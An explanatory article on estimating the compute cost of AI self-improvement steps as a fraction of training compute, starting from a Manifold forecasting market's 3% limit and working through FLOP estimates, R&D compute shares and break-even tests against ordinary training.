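# The compute cost of AI self-improvement steps as a fraction of training compute

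## The forecasting question that set a limit of three per cent

An AI system improves itself when it finds a change to its own training, weights or surrounding software that makes it, or its successor, measurably better. Finding and testing such a change takes compute. Forecasters who ask whether AI systems will soon be able to do this sometimes set a limit on that compute, expressed as a fraction of the compute used to train a named model.

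In 2023, Nathan Helm-Burger, who writes on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, set a limit of 3% of training compute for a self-improvement step. He chose the figure on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on each other's questions and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. He explained his choice in the comments under the question *Will GPT-5 be capable of recursive self-improvement?*, and his reasons had little to do with how AI systems work.

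### Basic terms

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a large language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it performs well, and training compute is the total FLOP this takes. According to the law blog Inside Privacy's account of the International AI Safety Report 2026, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. For a run of that size, 3% is 3 × 10^24 FLOP and 0.1% is 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-5.

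Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever led to success. Running the finished model is called inference. Inference doesn't change the model's weights, but it does use compute. An AI system that works as a researcher uses compute for inference each time it drafts an idea and for a trial run each time it tests one.

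A scaffold is the code, prompts, tools and memory that a developer puts around a model whose weights stay fixed. AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 set itself tasks and work through them in a loop, is an early example.

A self-improvement step is one change to a model, its scaffold or its successor's training that the AI system finds largely by itself and yields a measurable gain. Recursive self-improvement is a series of such steps in which later versions are better at making further improvements. Some developers reserve the term for a more demanding case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies it in the June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* to a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "We are not there yet".

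### What the market asks

Helm-Burger's standard is lower than Anthropic's in several ways. He asks whether GPT-5 will be capable of recursive self-improvement with minimal prompt engineering or scaffolding. The system does not have to change its own weights, since wrappers and memory systems that access the model through a programming interface also count. It also does not have to make scientific discoveries in the early stages. Successfully integrating published work that is not yet part of the model is enough.

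The market's hardest condition to meet is that the improvement be "recursive". The system has to show several steps of clear improvement, the later steps must be demonstrably better than the earlier ones at producing further improvements, and later generations must make advances that the first could not. Gains that soon level off do not count. Helm-Burger's example is GPT-4 with Reflexion, a technique in which a language model comments on its own failed attempt and then tries again. When a trader asked whether humans improve themselves recursively in this sense, Helm-Burger answered that they will not until they can substantially alter their brains, because he meant something stronger than ordinary learning.

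Finally, it must be possible to demonstrate all this clearly with less than 3% of the FLOP used to train GPT-5. The limit seems to cover the whole demonstration, which has several steps, so a single step would have to use much less than 3%. Helm-Burger does not say whether failed attempts count towards the limit, or whether GPT-5's training compute includes post-training. If failed attempts do count, a system that tries a thousand ideas to find one good one could exceed the limit even if the successful attempt alone would not.

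### How the number came about

The original question had no compute limit. A trader, Noa Nabeshima, asked how much compute the improvements could take and suggested a rough threshold as a percentage of GPT-5's training compute. Helm-Burger first replied that a step should take less compute than getting about the same gain by training. Nabeshima then asked whether a step could use as much compute as GPT-5's entire training run. Helm-Burger said he had not been thinking of anything that large and would resolve the market to NO if the smallest workable step took more compute than the whole run. Nabeshima pressed him again, offering 3%, 10%, 30% and 50% as candidates, and Helm-Burger chose 3%.

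He explained on Manifold that he chose 3% because he thought a larger amount would be implausible to measure, not because the number "constrains reality in some meaningful way". He did not elaborate, but his other remarks suggest why he thought so. An experiment that uses a large share of a frontier training run's compute can only take place inside the company that owns the model, and he expected that the public would not know about it at first.

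The limit also served to make the bet interesting. In a LessWrong post, *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*, Helm-Burger described a larger effort that he was about 95% confident would work for at least a few rounds, and he noted that he had given the market a scenario with less engineering and less compute so that the odds would be more balanced. The larger effort would belong to the model's owners, who have its source code and weights, and would cost millions of dollars. It would run as follows:

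- The system applies a wide range of prompts to every potentially relevant paper and code repository, and extracts ideas that might improve a language model.
- It turns the ideas into code, checks that the code runs, and feeds any errors back to the model for debugging.
- It trains very small models with each change that survives, on a variety of small datasets.
- Changes that look promising go on to medium-sized tests, and the best of those to large ones.
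- Further prompts ask the model to improve the prompts and the tests themselves, so that the system discards bad ideas while they are still cheap.

Helm-Burger guessed that about 0.1% of the suggestions would succeed, which he thought would be enough if the owners could generate and test millions of them. One commenter on the post asked how much compute a million parallel tests would take. Another pointed out that at such a low success rate, even slightly imperfect tests would let through mostly false positives. If a test wrongly passes one bad idea in a hundred, a million candidates will produce about 1,000 real improvements and about 10,000 spurious ones.

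Helm-Burger replied that he expected strong improvements, visible in a model of 100,000 parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and still visible at each tenfold increase up to 10 billion and beyond. Small, cheap tests would then answer most of the question. He also accepted that if the improvements were so subtle that only a full multimillion-dollar training run could reveal them, recursive self-improvement would probably not take off. A limit of 3% is therefore reasonable only if small experiments predict large ones, which he expected but gave no evidence for.

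### A tenth of a percent, and fifty to a hundred

Right after setting the limit, Helm-Burger said he expected the process to show up far below it, at less than a tenth of a percent of training compute. He pictured small steps, visible on several benchmarks, through which an observer could draw a straight or rising line and say the trend might plausibly continue.

At the end of 2023, after discussions with other people, he added a second estimate. He now expected that improving GPT-5 by as much as it had improved on GPT-4 would take 50% to 100% of the original training compute. He did not change the market's terms and remained confident that clear evidence would appear at 3% or less.

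The two estimates differ by a factor of 500 or more, but someone can consistently believe both because they are for different things. The estimate of 0.1% is for a demonstration. A laboratory might use that much compute to show that a change suggested by the AI system lets small models learn faster, and that the improved system then finds another such change. The estimate of 50% to 100% is for a generation of progress, which means turning a large number of such changes into a full-sized model that is broadly better.

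The revision still greatly increased the compute that self-improvement seemed to need, from almost none per step in the earlier comment to about as much per generation as training the model took. That could still save compute if the ordinary route to the next generation takes several times GPT-5's compute. But it puts the process that Helm-Burger thought most consequential well outside his own limit, so a YES would be evidence only about the beginnings of that process. He thought early success would give OpenAI a strong incentive to invest in the rest, but wrote in the post that it was unclear whether the improvements would then accelerate or taper off.

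### Price and premise

Manifold users put the chance at 15% on 30 November 2024 and at 14% by 16 April 2025. OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the date at which Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) resolved. The Manifold market was still open when last recorded on 7 February 2026, at 16% and due to close in 2026.

These prices are weak evidence. Total trading grew only from about 78,000 to about 80,000 units of play money between the first copy and the last, although GPT-5 came out in between. Helm-Burger also added a note that extended the question to other AI systems, which would have favoured his own position. One trader complained that he held 98% of the roughly 18,200 YES shares. Helm-Burger removed the note, promised a separate market and offered to bring in a third party as arbiter.

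Helm-Burger's market has been slow to resolve because it depends on a series of experiments and a count of their FLOP, and only OpenAI is in a good position to supply either for its own work. A simpler Manifold question, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, needed only a public statement and resolved to NO on 8 August, the day after the announcement. Helm-Burger foresaw the problem and, replying to a commenter who doubted that the public would ever know, allowed that his market might end without a verdict.

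Claims of partial self-improvement do not settle the question. Days before the 16% reading, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company claims helped to engineer itself, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026). The statement quoted in the essay describes how Codex is accelerating OpenAI's research projects, but it does not demonstrate several compounding steps within a compute limit.

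The question's premise is that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. In a comment, Helm-Burger described this as his assumption, not part of the resolution criteria, and added that a much smaller advance would make a YES much less likely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared the two jumps using a method it calls naive, and found dramatic gains in both on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. The forecaster Peter Wildeford was less impressed in *GPT-5*. He noted that the model did about as well as its rivals from Google and xAI on a set of PhD-level science questions and failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on a test of abstract reasoning, and he supposed that OpenAI had given up chasing a big leap in intelligence. The two assessments differ mostly because Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, which was more than two years old by then,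 while Wildeford compared it with that summer's rival models. Since the market's premise concerns GPT-4, Epoch AI's comparison is more relevant, and it gives the premise fair support.

### Three meanings of "feasible"

The market is difficult largely because it combines several questions. Calling self-improvement feasible may mean that an AI system can carry out a step at all, that the step is worth the compute it uses, or that the system can keep taking such steps.

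The easiest question to settle is whether a step is possible. GPT-4 gave better answers with Reflexion than without it, so by Helm-Burger's own account a system had already made a small improvement of this kind in 2023.

A step is worthwhile if it brings more than the same compute would have brought through ordinary training. Helm-Burger's first reply to Nabeshima used this principle, which requires a common unit for gains. Epoch AI uses the compute-equivalent gain, in which a gain of 2x means that a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the compute. The 3% limit is a poor substitute for such a comparison because it does not depend on what the step achieves. A step that uses 2% of training compute falls within the limit even if 1% more training would have brought the same improvement, while a step that uses 60% and delivers a full generation of progress exceeds it, though it could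 be the laboratory's best use of compute so far.

Repetition is the hardest to show, and people disagree about how much of it to require. In a LessWrong discussion under a post by Nesov, a commenter called TsviBT granted that an improvement might be iterable and self-applicable, but asked whether its trajectory was bounded or unbounded, since the outcomes would be very different. One contributor to *Sparks of RSI?* would not call anything recursive self-improvement unless it eventually goes far beyond modern civilisation. No experiment at 3% of training compute could meet that standard. Helm-Burger asks only that the trend look at least linear over the observable range. He believed that this, together with steps that use less compute than ordinary training, would identify an accelerating process. A linear trend is weaker evidence of acceleration than he believed. If each step uses the same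 compute and brings the same gain, progress is steady, and later versions are better at improving themselves only if the remaining improvements have become harder to find.

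## Counting the compute of a step and of a training run

To check a self-improvement step against a limit such as 3%, a forecaster has to calculate f, the compute spent on the step divided by the training compute of a named reference model. Helm-Burger named GPT-5 as the reference model but did not fully specify what to count as compute for the step or for the training run. Different choices can change f by a factor of a hundred or more.

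### Two ways to estimate training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, multiplying nearly every parameter by an input and adding up the results. By convention, a multiplication and an addition count as two FLOP. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses this convention to estimate AI agents' compute. A dense model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token at inference.

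Training needs about 6N FLOP per token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes the same 2N. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4N. This gives the formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a dense model with 32 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^12), or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating a 10,000-token answer with the trained model takes about 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP, so the training compute would be enough for nearly two billion such answers.

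Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can use a different formula:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that a chip can perform. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic, since chips also spend time waiting for data and for each other. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that pre-training Olmo 3 32B, an open dense model from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 1.05 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 30% utilisation the run used about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is close to the 1.2 × 10^24 above for a model of the same size, but both estimates are rough because the earlier one relies on an assumed token count and this one on an assumed utilisation.

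Outsiders often have to choose the formula that fits what they know. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware used to train GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model before GPT-5, than about its FLOP. It estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, basing the number of H100s partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. At 35% utilisation, the low estimates give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the high estimates give 4.9 × 10^26.

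Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design rather than a dense one. Their layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Both per-token rules then apply to the active parameters, which are those the token passes through. The others take up memory but add no arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two such models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token, and the smaller has 284 billion, with 13 billion active.

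Counting a model's total parameters instead of its active ones can produce impossible results. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies the chips ran at about 33% of their peak speed. Counting all the parameters gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have required the chips to run at six times their peak speed.

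The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter also leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the part of a model that compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, so it adds little for short documents but a good deal for the long transcripts that AI agents produce.

### How large reinforcement learning has become

The narrowest denominator counts only pre-training compute. Adding post-training used to make almost no difference, because most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). But around September 2024, researchers found ways to get large gains from more reinforcement learning in models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's first such models, Epoch AI estimated that the extra training used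 1% to 30% as much compute as training the base model.

The largest shares come from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor claims in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training its coding model took more compute than pre-training the base model. It says that 85% of the compute for a later version, Composer 2.5, went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Cursor gives no FLOP counts for either model, and the 85% includes training other than reinforcement learning. A company that starts from someone else's base model also has less reason to spend on pre-training than a developer that builds its own.

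*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough comparison of reinforcement learning and pre-training compute. Xiaomi's Pro model has 42 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Each reinforcement learning step used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, and Xiaomi charts 30 steps. If those steps were the whole run, the model learned from about 96 billion tokens. Generating them at 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on them at 6 takes 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of pre-training compute. The sequences averaged well over 100,000 tokens, and at that length attention adds about 60% to this figure, based on the layer sizes Xiaomi gives. The total is still below 1%, but it excludes the compute for grading the model's attempts and for attempts that Xiaomi discarded.

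Olmo 3 gives a similar result. The reasoning version of the 32B model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens in reinforcement learning, which by the same rule took 0.4% of the 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP estimated above for pre-training. Reinforcement learning's share of chip-hours was much larger. The post-training specific to this version took about 9% as many chip-hours as the base model, and Morrison and colleagues attribute 17% of the whole project's chip-hours, including experiments, to reinforcement learning.

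*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a formula, fitted to small models, that predicts performance from the compute spent on each stage of training. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to 28% for those with 680 million. The largest budget in the calculation was 10^21 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of a frontier run, so the trend is a weak guide to how much compute OpenAI or Google should spend on reinforcement learning.

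For closed frontier models, the share could lie almost anywhere in this range. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected post-training to grow so fast that tripling it would soon be much like tripling the whole training budget. In another article, Epoch AI warns that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning. This uncertainty is tolerable for the ratio f, because if reinforcement learning now takes as much compute as pre-training, including it in the denominator only halves f.

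### Final runs and the research behind them

It matters more whether the count includes only the final training run or all research and development. The final run produces the model that a developer releases. Before it, the developer trains many trial models, generates data and sometimes completes models it never releases.

Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion in total. It then estimated that renting the chips for the final runs of models OpenAI released or announced between about spring 2024 and spring 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, would have cost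 roughly $500 million.

The press reports draw on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The two-year assumption is also a guess, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Assuming four years instead, the total would be $7 billion, and the final runs would be about 7% of it. If OpenAI spent only the reported $4 billion, the final runs would be 12% of the total.

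In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, converted those models' FLOP into dollars, and ran 50,000 simulations to allow for uncertainty about prices and utilisation. Morrison and colleagues had direct records for Olmo 3, so they could count chip-hours instead.

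| Developer or model | R&D compute | Share used by final runs | 3% of final runs, as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 0.7% |

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. The Olmo 3 figure leaves out a large amount of synthetic data that the Allen Institute for AI generated on a different kind of chip.

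The agreement is still good for organisations that differ so much in size, and the Olmo 3 records suggest a reason. Experiments took 68.5% of the chip-hours in pre-training but more than 90% in every stage of post-training, because each post-training stage has its own data and settings to test and a comparatively small final run. Morrison and colleagues found a share of only about 50% for earlier models with a simpler training process.

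On OpenAI's 2024 figures, 3% of the final runs would be about $14 million, or 0.3% of R&D compute spending. The rest of that spending, on experiments, data and unreleased models, was about nine times the cost of the final runs, so a system held to the 3% limit would have about a three-hundredth of the compute that OpenAI's staff used for those purposes. The real fraction would be smaller, because Helm-Burger's limit refers to one model and these figures cover a year's releases.

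### What to count in a step

The numerator has at least five parts:

- Proposing changes takes inference, from reading papers to debugging code.
- Failed candidates use compute in trial runs, even though nothing from them reaches the improved model.
- Verification consists of larger or repeated runs that check whether an apparent gain is real.
- Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training.
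- Applying the winning change means training the full-sized model with it.

A hypothetical step shows how much compute each part can use. Suppose the reference model has 100 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 50 trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The same model then acts as the researcher and proposes 1,000 changes. It tests all of them on small models and the best 20 on larger ones, and finds one that works, which matches Helm-Burger's guess of a 0.1% success rate. The change is a new kind of synthetic training text, so the model generates a trillion tokens of it and trains on them.

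| Part of the step | Assumptions | FLOP | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing changes | 1,000 ideas, 10 million tokens each | 2 × 10^21 | 0.01% |
| Small trials | 1,000 models, 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens each | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.4% |
| Verification | 20 models, 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens each | 2.4 × 10^23 | 0.8% |
| Synthetic data | 1 trillion tokens from the reference model | 2 × 10^23 | 0.7% |
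| Applying the change | Training the reference model on 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^23 | 2.0% |
| Total | | 1.16 × 10^24 | 3.9% |

When everything is counted, the step exceeds a 3% limit. If the count leaves out the 999 failures, at both the small and the larger scale, f falls to 2.7%. If it instead leaves out the training that applies the change, f falls to 1.9%, or to 1.2% if the synthetic data is also left out. A developer that counted only the proposal and tests of the successful idea could claim 0.04%, about a hundredth of the full figure.

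The choice of denominator can also change the conclusion. If post-training added 30% to the reference model's compute, which is the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's early reasoning models, the full step would be just under 3% of the total. If that total were a tenth of the developer's R&D compute, the step would be 0.3% of R&D compute.

Proposing changes takes almost no compute here. Even a hundred times as many tokens per idea would add less than 1% to f. The compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to ignore. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues estimate that generating the data caused 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final runs. Epoch AI also raises, but does not settle, the question of whether a smaller model's training compute should include the training of a larger model that wrote text for it.

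The largest disagreement is likely to be over whether to count the compute used to apply the change. Some changes, such as a new architecture, require the developer to train a model from scratch. Counting that run would add 100% to f and make every such step fail. But if the developer was about to train a successor anyway, the change requires no extra compute, and the run arguably shouldn't be counted in any step's numerator.

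The most defensible rule is to count all compute the developer would not have used without the step, including failed attempts, and to report the training that applies the change separately. Readers can then see whether a low ratio comes from an efficient search or from leaving some compute out of the count.

### GPT-5 as a denominator

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts, token counts or training FLOP for their flagship models, so outsiders depend on estimates. The ratio for GPT-5 would therefore be imprecise even if the compute of the self-improvement step were known exactly. For open models, outsiders can calculate pre-training compute directly from the published parameter and token counts.

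| Model | Basis | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 15 billion active parameters, 48 trillion tokens | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4o | Epoch AI's range | 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's ranges for chips and days, 35% utilisation | 1.1 × 10^26 to 4.9 × 10^26 |
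| GPT-5 | Epoch AI's judgement | Probably less than GPT-4.5 |

The open models in the table used less compute than OpenAI's main models of 2024 and 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes its model's narrower world knowledge, compared with the leading closed models, to fewer total training FLOP.

Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In its example, new reasoning techniques might let a developer match a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training while spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving in pre-training a rough estimate from limited data. With these figures, 3% of the training cost drops from about $6 million to less than $0.7 million. Making the reference model more efficient therefore lowers the limit,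 so a step that passed before can fail afterward.

A wide range for GPT-5's training compute would be 10^25 FLOP (the low end for GPT-4o) to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP (the high end for GPT-4.5). Three per cent of that is between 3 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The hypothetical step above, at 1.16 × 10^24 FLOP, would be 12% of training compute at the low end of the range and 0.2% at the high end. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a step exceeds the 3% limit unless it is far above or far below it.

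Total development compute, however, probably rose. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and concludes that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments. OpenAI thus had more compute for experiments while a limit tied to the final run's compute would have become tighter.

### Why dollars and FLOP give different ratios

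Much of this evidence is in dollars or chip-hours, while Helm-Burger's limit is in FLOP. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by the chip's peak speed and its utilisation to get chip time, then multiplying by the rental price. At the same price and peak speed, a job at 10% utilisation costs three times as much per FLOP as one at 30%.

Utilisation differs most between training and generating text. A chip can process many tokens at once during training, but during generation the model produces each sequence one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, which includes much generation, they give 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, which suggests that these figures are uncertain.

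Generating attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning and training on them for 43.5%, although generation needs only about a third as many FLOP per token. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning, about 15% of the roughly $17 million that pre-training would have cost at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. In FLOP, reinforcement learning was less than 1% of pre-training. This gap implies a utilisation of only about 1% during reinforcement learning, so the FLOP estimate may omit steps beyond the 30 in Xiaomi's chart or a large number of discarded attempts.

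Olmo 3 had the same bottleneck. Generating the attempts took about eight times as long as the corresponding training step, and the chips reserved for training spent about 75% of their time waiting for attempts.

In the hypothetical step, the price of generation affects the cost mainly through the synthetic data. If generation runs at 10% utilisation, the experiments at 15%, and full-sized training at 25%, the step costs about $3.8 million, compared with $67 million for pre-training the reference model. The step is then 5.7% of pre-training in dollars, up from 3.9% in FLOP.

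The share of final runs in R&D needs the same correction. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's other R&D work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would make up about 17% of R&D compute measured in FLOP, compared with 10% measured in dollars, and 3% of their compute would be 0.5% of the total. Only the developers have the records to replace such assumptions with measurements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the division of R&D spending between people, data, experiments and inference among the biggest unknowns that AI companies could feasibly resolve publicly.

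## When a step is cheaper than more training

The ratio f measures only how much compute a step uses. To judge whether the step is worthwhile, a developer also has to estimate how much additional training compute would produce the same gain.

### The gain as a multiple of training compute

The compute-equivalent gain, G, is the training compute an ordinary model would need to match an improved model's score, divided by the compute the improved model used. On a graph of test score against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, ordinary models that differ only in training compute lie on a rising curve. The improved model sits above this curve, and a horizontal line drawn to its right meets the curve at the compute an ordinary model would need for the same score.

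Suppose ordinary models score 50% after 10^24 FLOP of training and 60% after 10^25, and the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute between those points. A technique that lifts the smaller model to 55% then has the same effect as training it with 10^24.5 FLOP, or about 3.2 × 10^24, so G is 3.2.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, add the condition that every model in the comparison should use its training compute optimally. Otherwise an ordinary model may need a lot of extra compute only because its developer allocated its training compute badly, which inflates G. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses the graph in the other direction, to measure how much less compute the improved method needs to match the old score. The two measurements agree only if the improvement is equivalent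 to multiplying training compute by the same factor at every scale.

G measures compute, not ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* speculatively estimates, based partly on exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that ten times the compute moves a model up by about one standard deviation among human test-takers. At that rate, a G of 1.5 would move it up by a little less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and a G of 1.02 by less than a hundredth.

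### The break-even test

Let T be the training compute of the reference model. A step uses f × T of compute, and afterwards the model performs like one trained with G × T.

If the developer can extend the old training run, it has already paid for T and needs only another (G − 1) × T to match the step. The step is cheaper if:

f < G − 1

If the developer has to start a new run, for example because the better model needs more parameters, ordinary training costs the full G × T. The step is then cheaper if:

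f < G

These tests put numbers on Helm-Burger's rule that a step should beat ordinary training.

| f | G | Cost of extending the old run | Is the step cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.02 | 2% of T | No |
| 3% | 1.5 | 50% of T | Yes |
| 60% | 3 | 200% of T | Yes |
| 0.1% | 1 | Nothing | No |

The two steps at 3% get opposite results, so a limit on f isn't enough to determine which steps are worth taking. The step with a G of 1.02 would pass the test for a new run, since 0.03 is less than 1.02, but few developers would train a model from scratch for a 2% gain.

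Extending a run usually takes somewhat more compute than (G − 1) × T, because the training data grows while the model stays the same size, which worsens the balance between them. The first test is therefore slightly too strict. If a step requires training from scratch, f is 1 + s, where s × T is the compute used by the search, and the second test becomes s < G − 1.

The hypothetical step in the previous section had an f of 3.9%, so it would need a G above 1.039. Benchmarks are too coarse to detect a gain that small. In one comparison of maths scores that Davidson and colleagues use, about 200 times more training compute raised the score from 52% to 72%. If the score rises evenly with each doubling of compute, 3.9% more compute adds about 0.14 percentage points, and a one-point gain corresponds to a G of 1.3. Chance alone moves the score on a 500-question test by about two points.

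Almost any step that uses little compute and produces a visible, genuine gain on a benchmark will therefore pass the test on that benchmark. It is harder to establish that the gain is genuine and extends to other tasks. Researchers can measure small gains using the model's error in predicting text, which is less noisy than benchmark scores. Epoch AI measured G this way for several algorithms, using a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters.

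### Charging for use

The test so far assumes that both options cost the same to run. Some techniques improve answers by generating many more tokens, so the developer pays for the improvement again with every answer. A larger model also costs more per token. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) compares options of equal quality by adding training and running costs over a model's lifetime. When one option is cheaper to train and the other cheaper to run, they cost the same at:

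break-even use = difference in training cost ÷ difference in running cost per token

The previous section's reference model has 100 billion active parameters and took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. If a step with an f of 3% and a G of 4 makes it generate ten times as many tokens per answer, the improved model uses ten times as much compute per answer. The alternative is a new run with twice the parameters and twice the data, which takes four times the training compute but produces a model that uses only twice as much compute per answer as the original.

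| Lifetime use, in tokens at the old answer length | Step (FLOP) | Larger model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 74 trillion | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 500 trillion | 1.0 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

The step takes about one-fortieth as much compute as more training for a trillion tokens of use, and three times as much for 500 trillion. If answers were 1,000 tokens long before the change, a service giving a billion answers a day would break even in about 74 days.

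Inference can also reverse the order in the step's favour. A step that used 4.5 times the reference model's training compute for the same G of 4 would fail both tests. But if it left inference compute per token unchanged, its total compute would fall below the larger model's after about 75 trillion tokens.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that a developer expecting heavy use can also do better by training a smaller model on more data than would be optimal for training alone, because the smaller model takes less compute to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts training and repeated sampling (several attempts at each problem) into one compute budget, and finds that small models with unusually long training are consistently the best use of it. A fair comparison sets a step against whichever of these alternatives takes the least compute, which need not be a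 larger model. Comparing FLOP also leaves out some of the resources needed to run each option, such as memory.

Davidson and colleagues point out that a single use of a system typically takes very little compute, so when the aim is to show that the system has some capability, the one-time compute used to improve it is more relevant than the compute used to run it. In a series of self-improvement steps, an improvement that increases the compute needed to run the model also increases the compute needed for later steps, because the improved model does the research for them.

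### Cheap gains in 2023

The main historical evidence for cheap gains is the survey that Davidson and colleagues published in December 2023. It covers post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and sorts them into five kinds:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something external, such as a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the text that the model receives, for example by adding solved examples.
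- Scaffolding enhancements structure the model's work and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution choice enhancements generate several answers and select one.
- Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than new experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on G, since the larger model would have needed more compute to catch up. When they found no such pair, they sometimes used a near match or fitted a curve to the scores of several models.

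| Technique | G | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | Over 20 on some benchmarks | 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought (prompting) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS agent (scaffolding) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 |
| Verification (solution choice) | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
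| Self-generated puzzles (data) | Over 22 on a coding benchmark | 0.04% | 1 |
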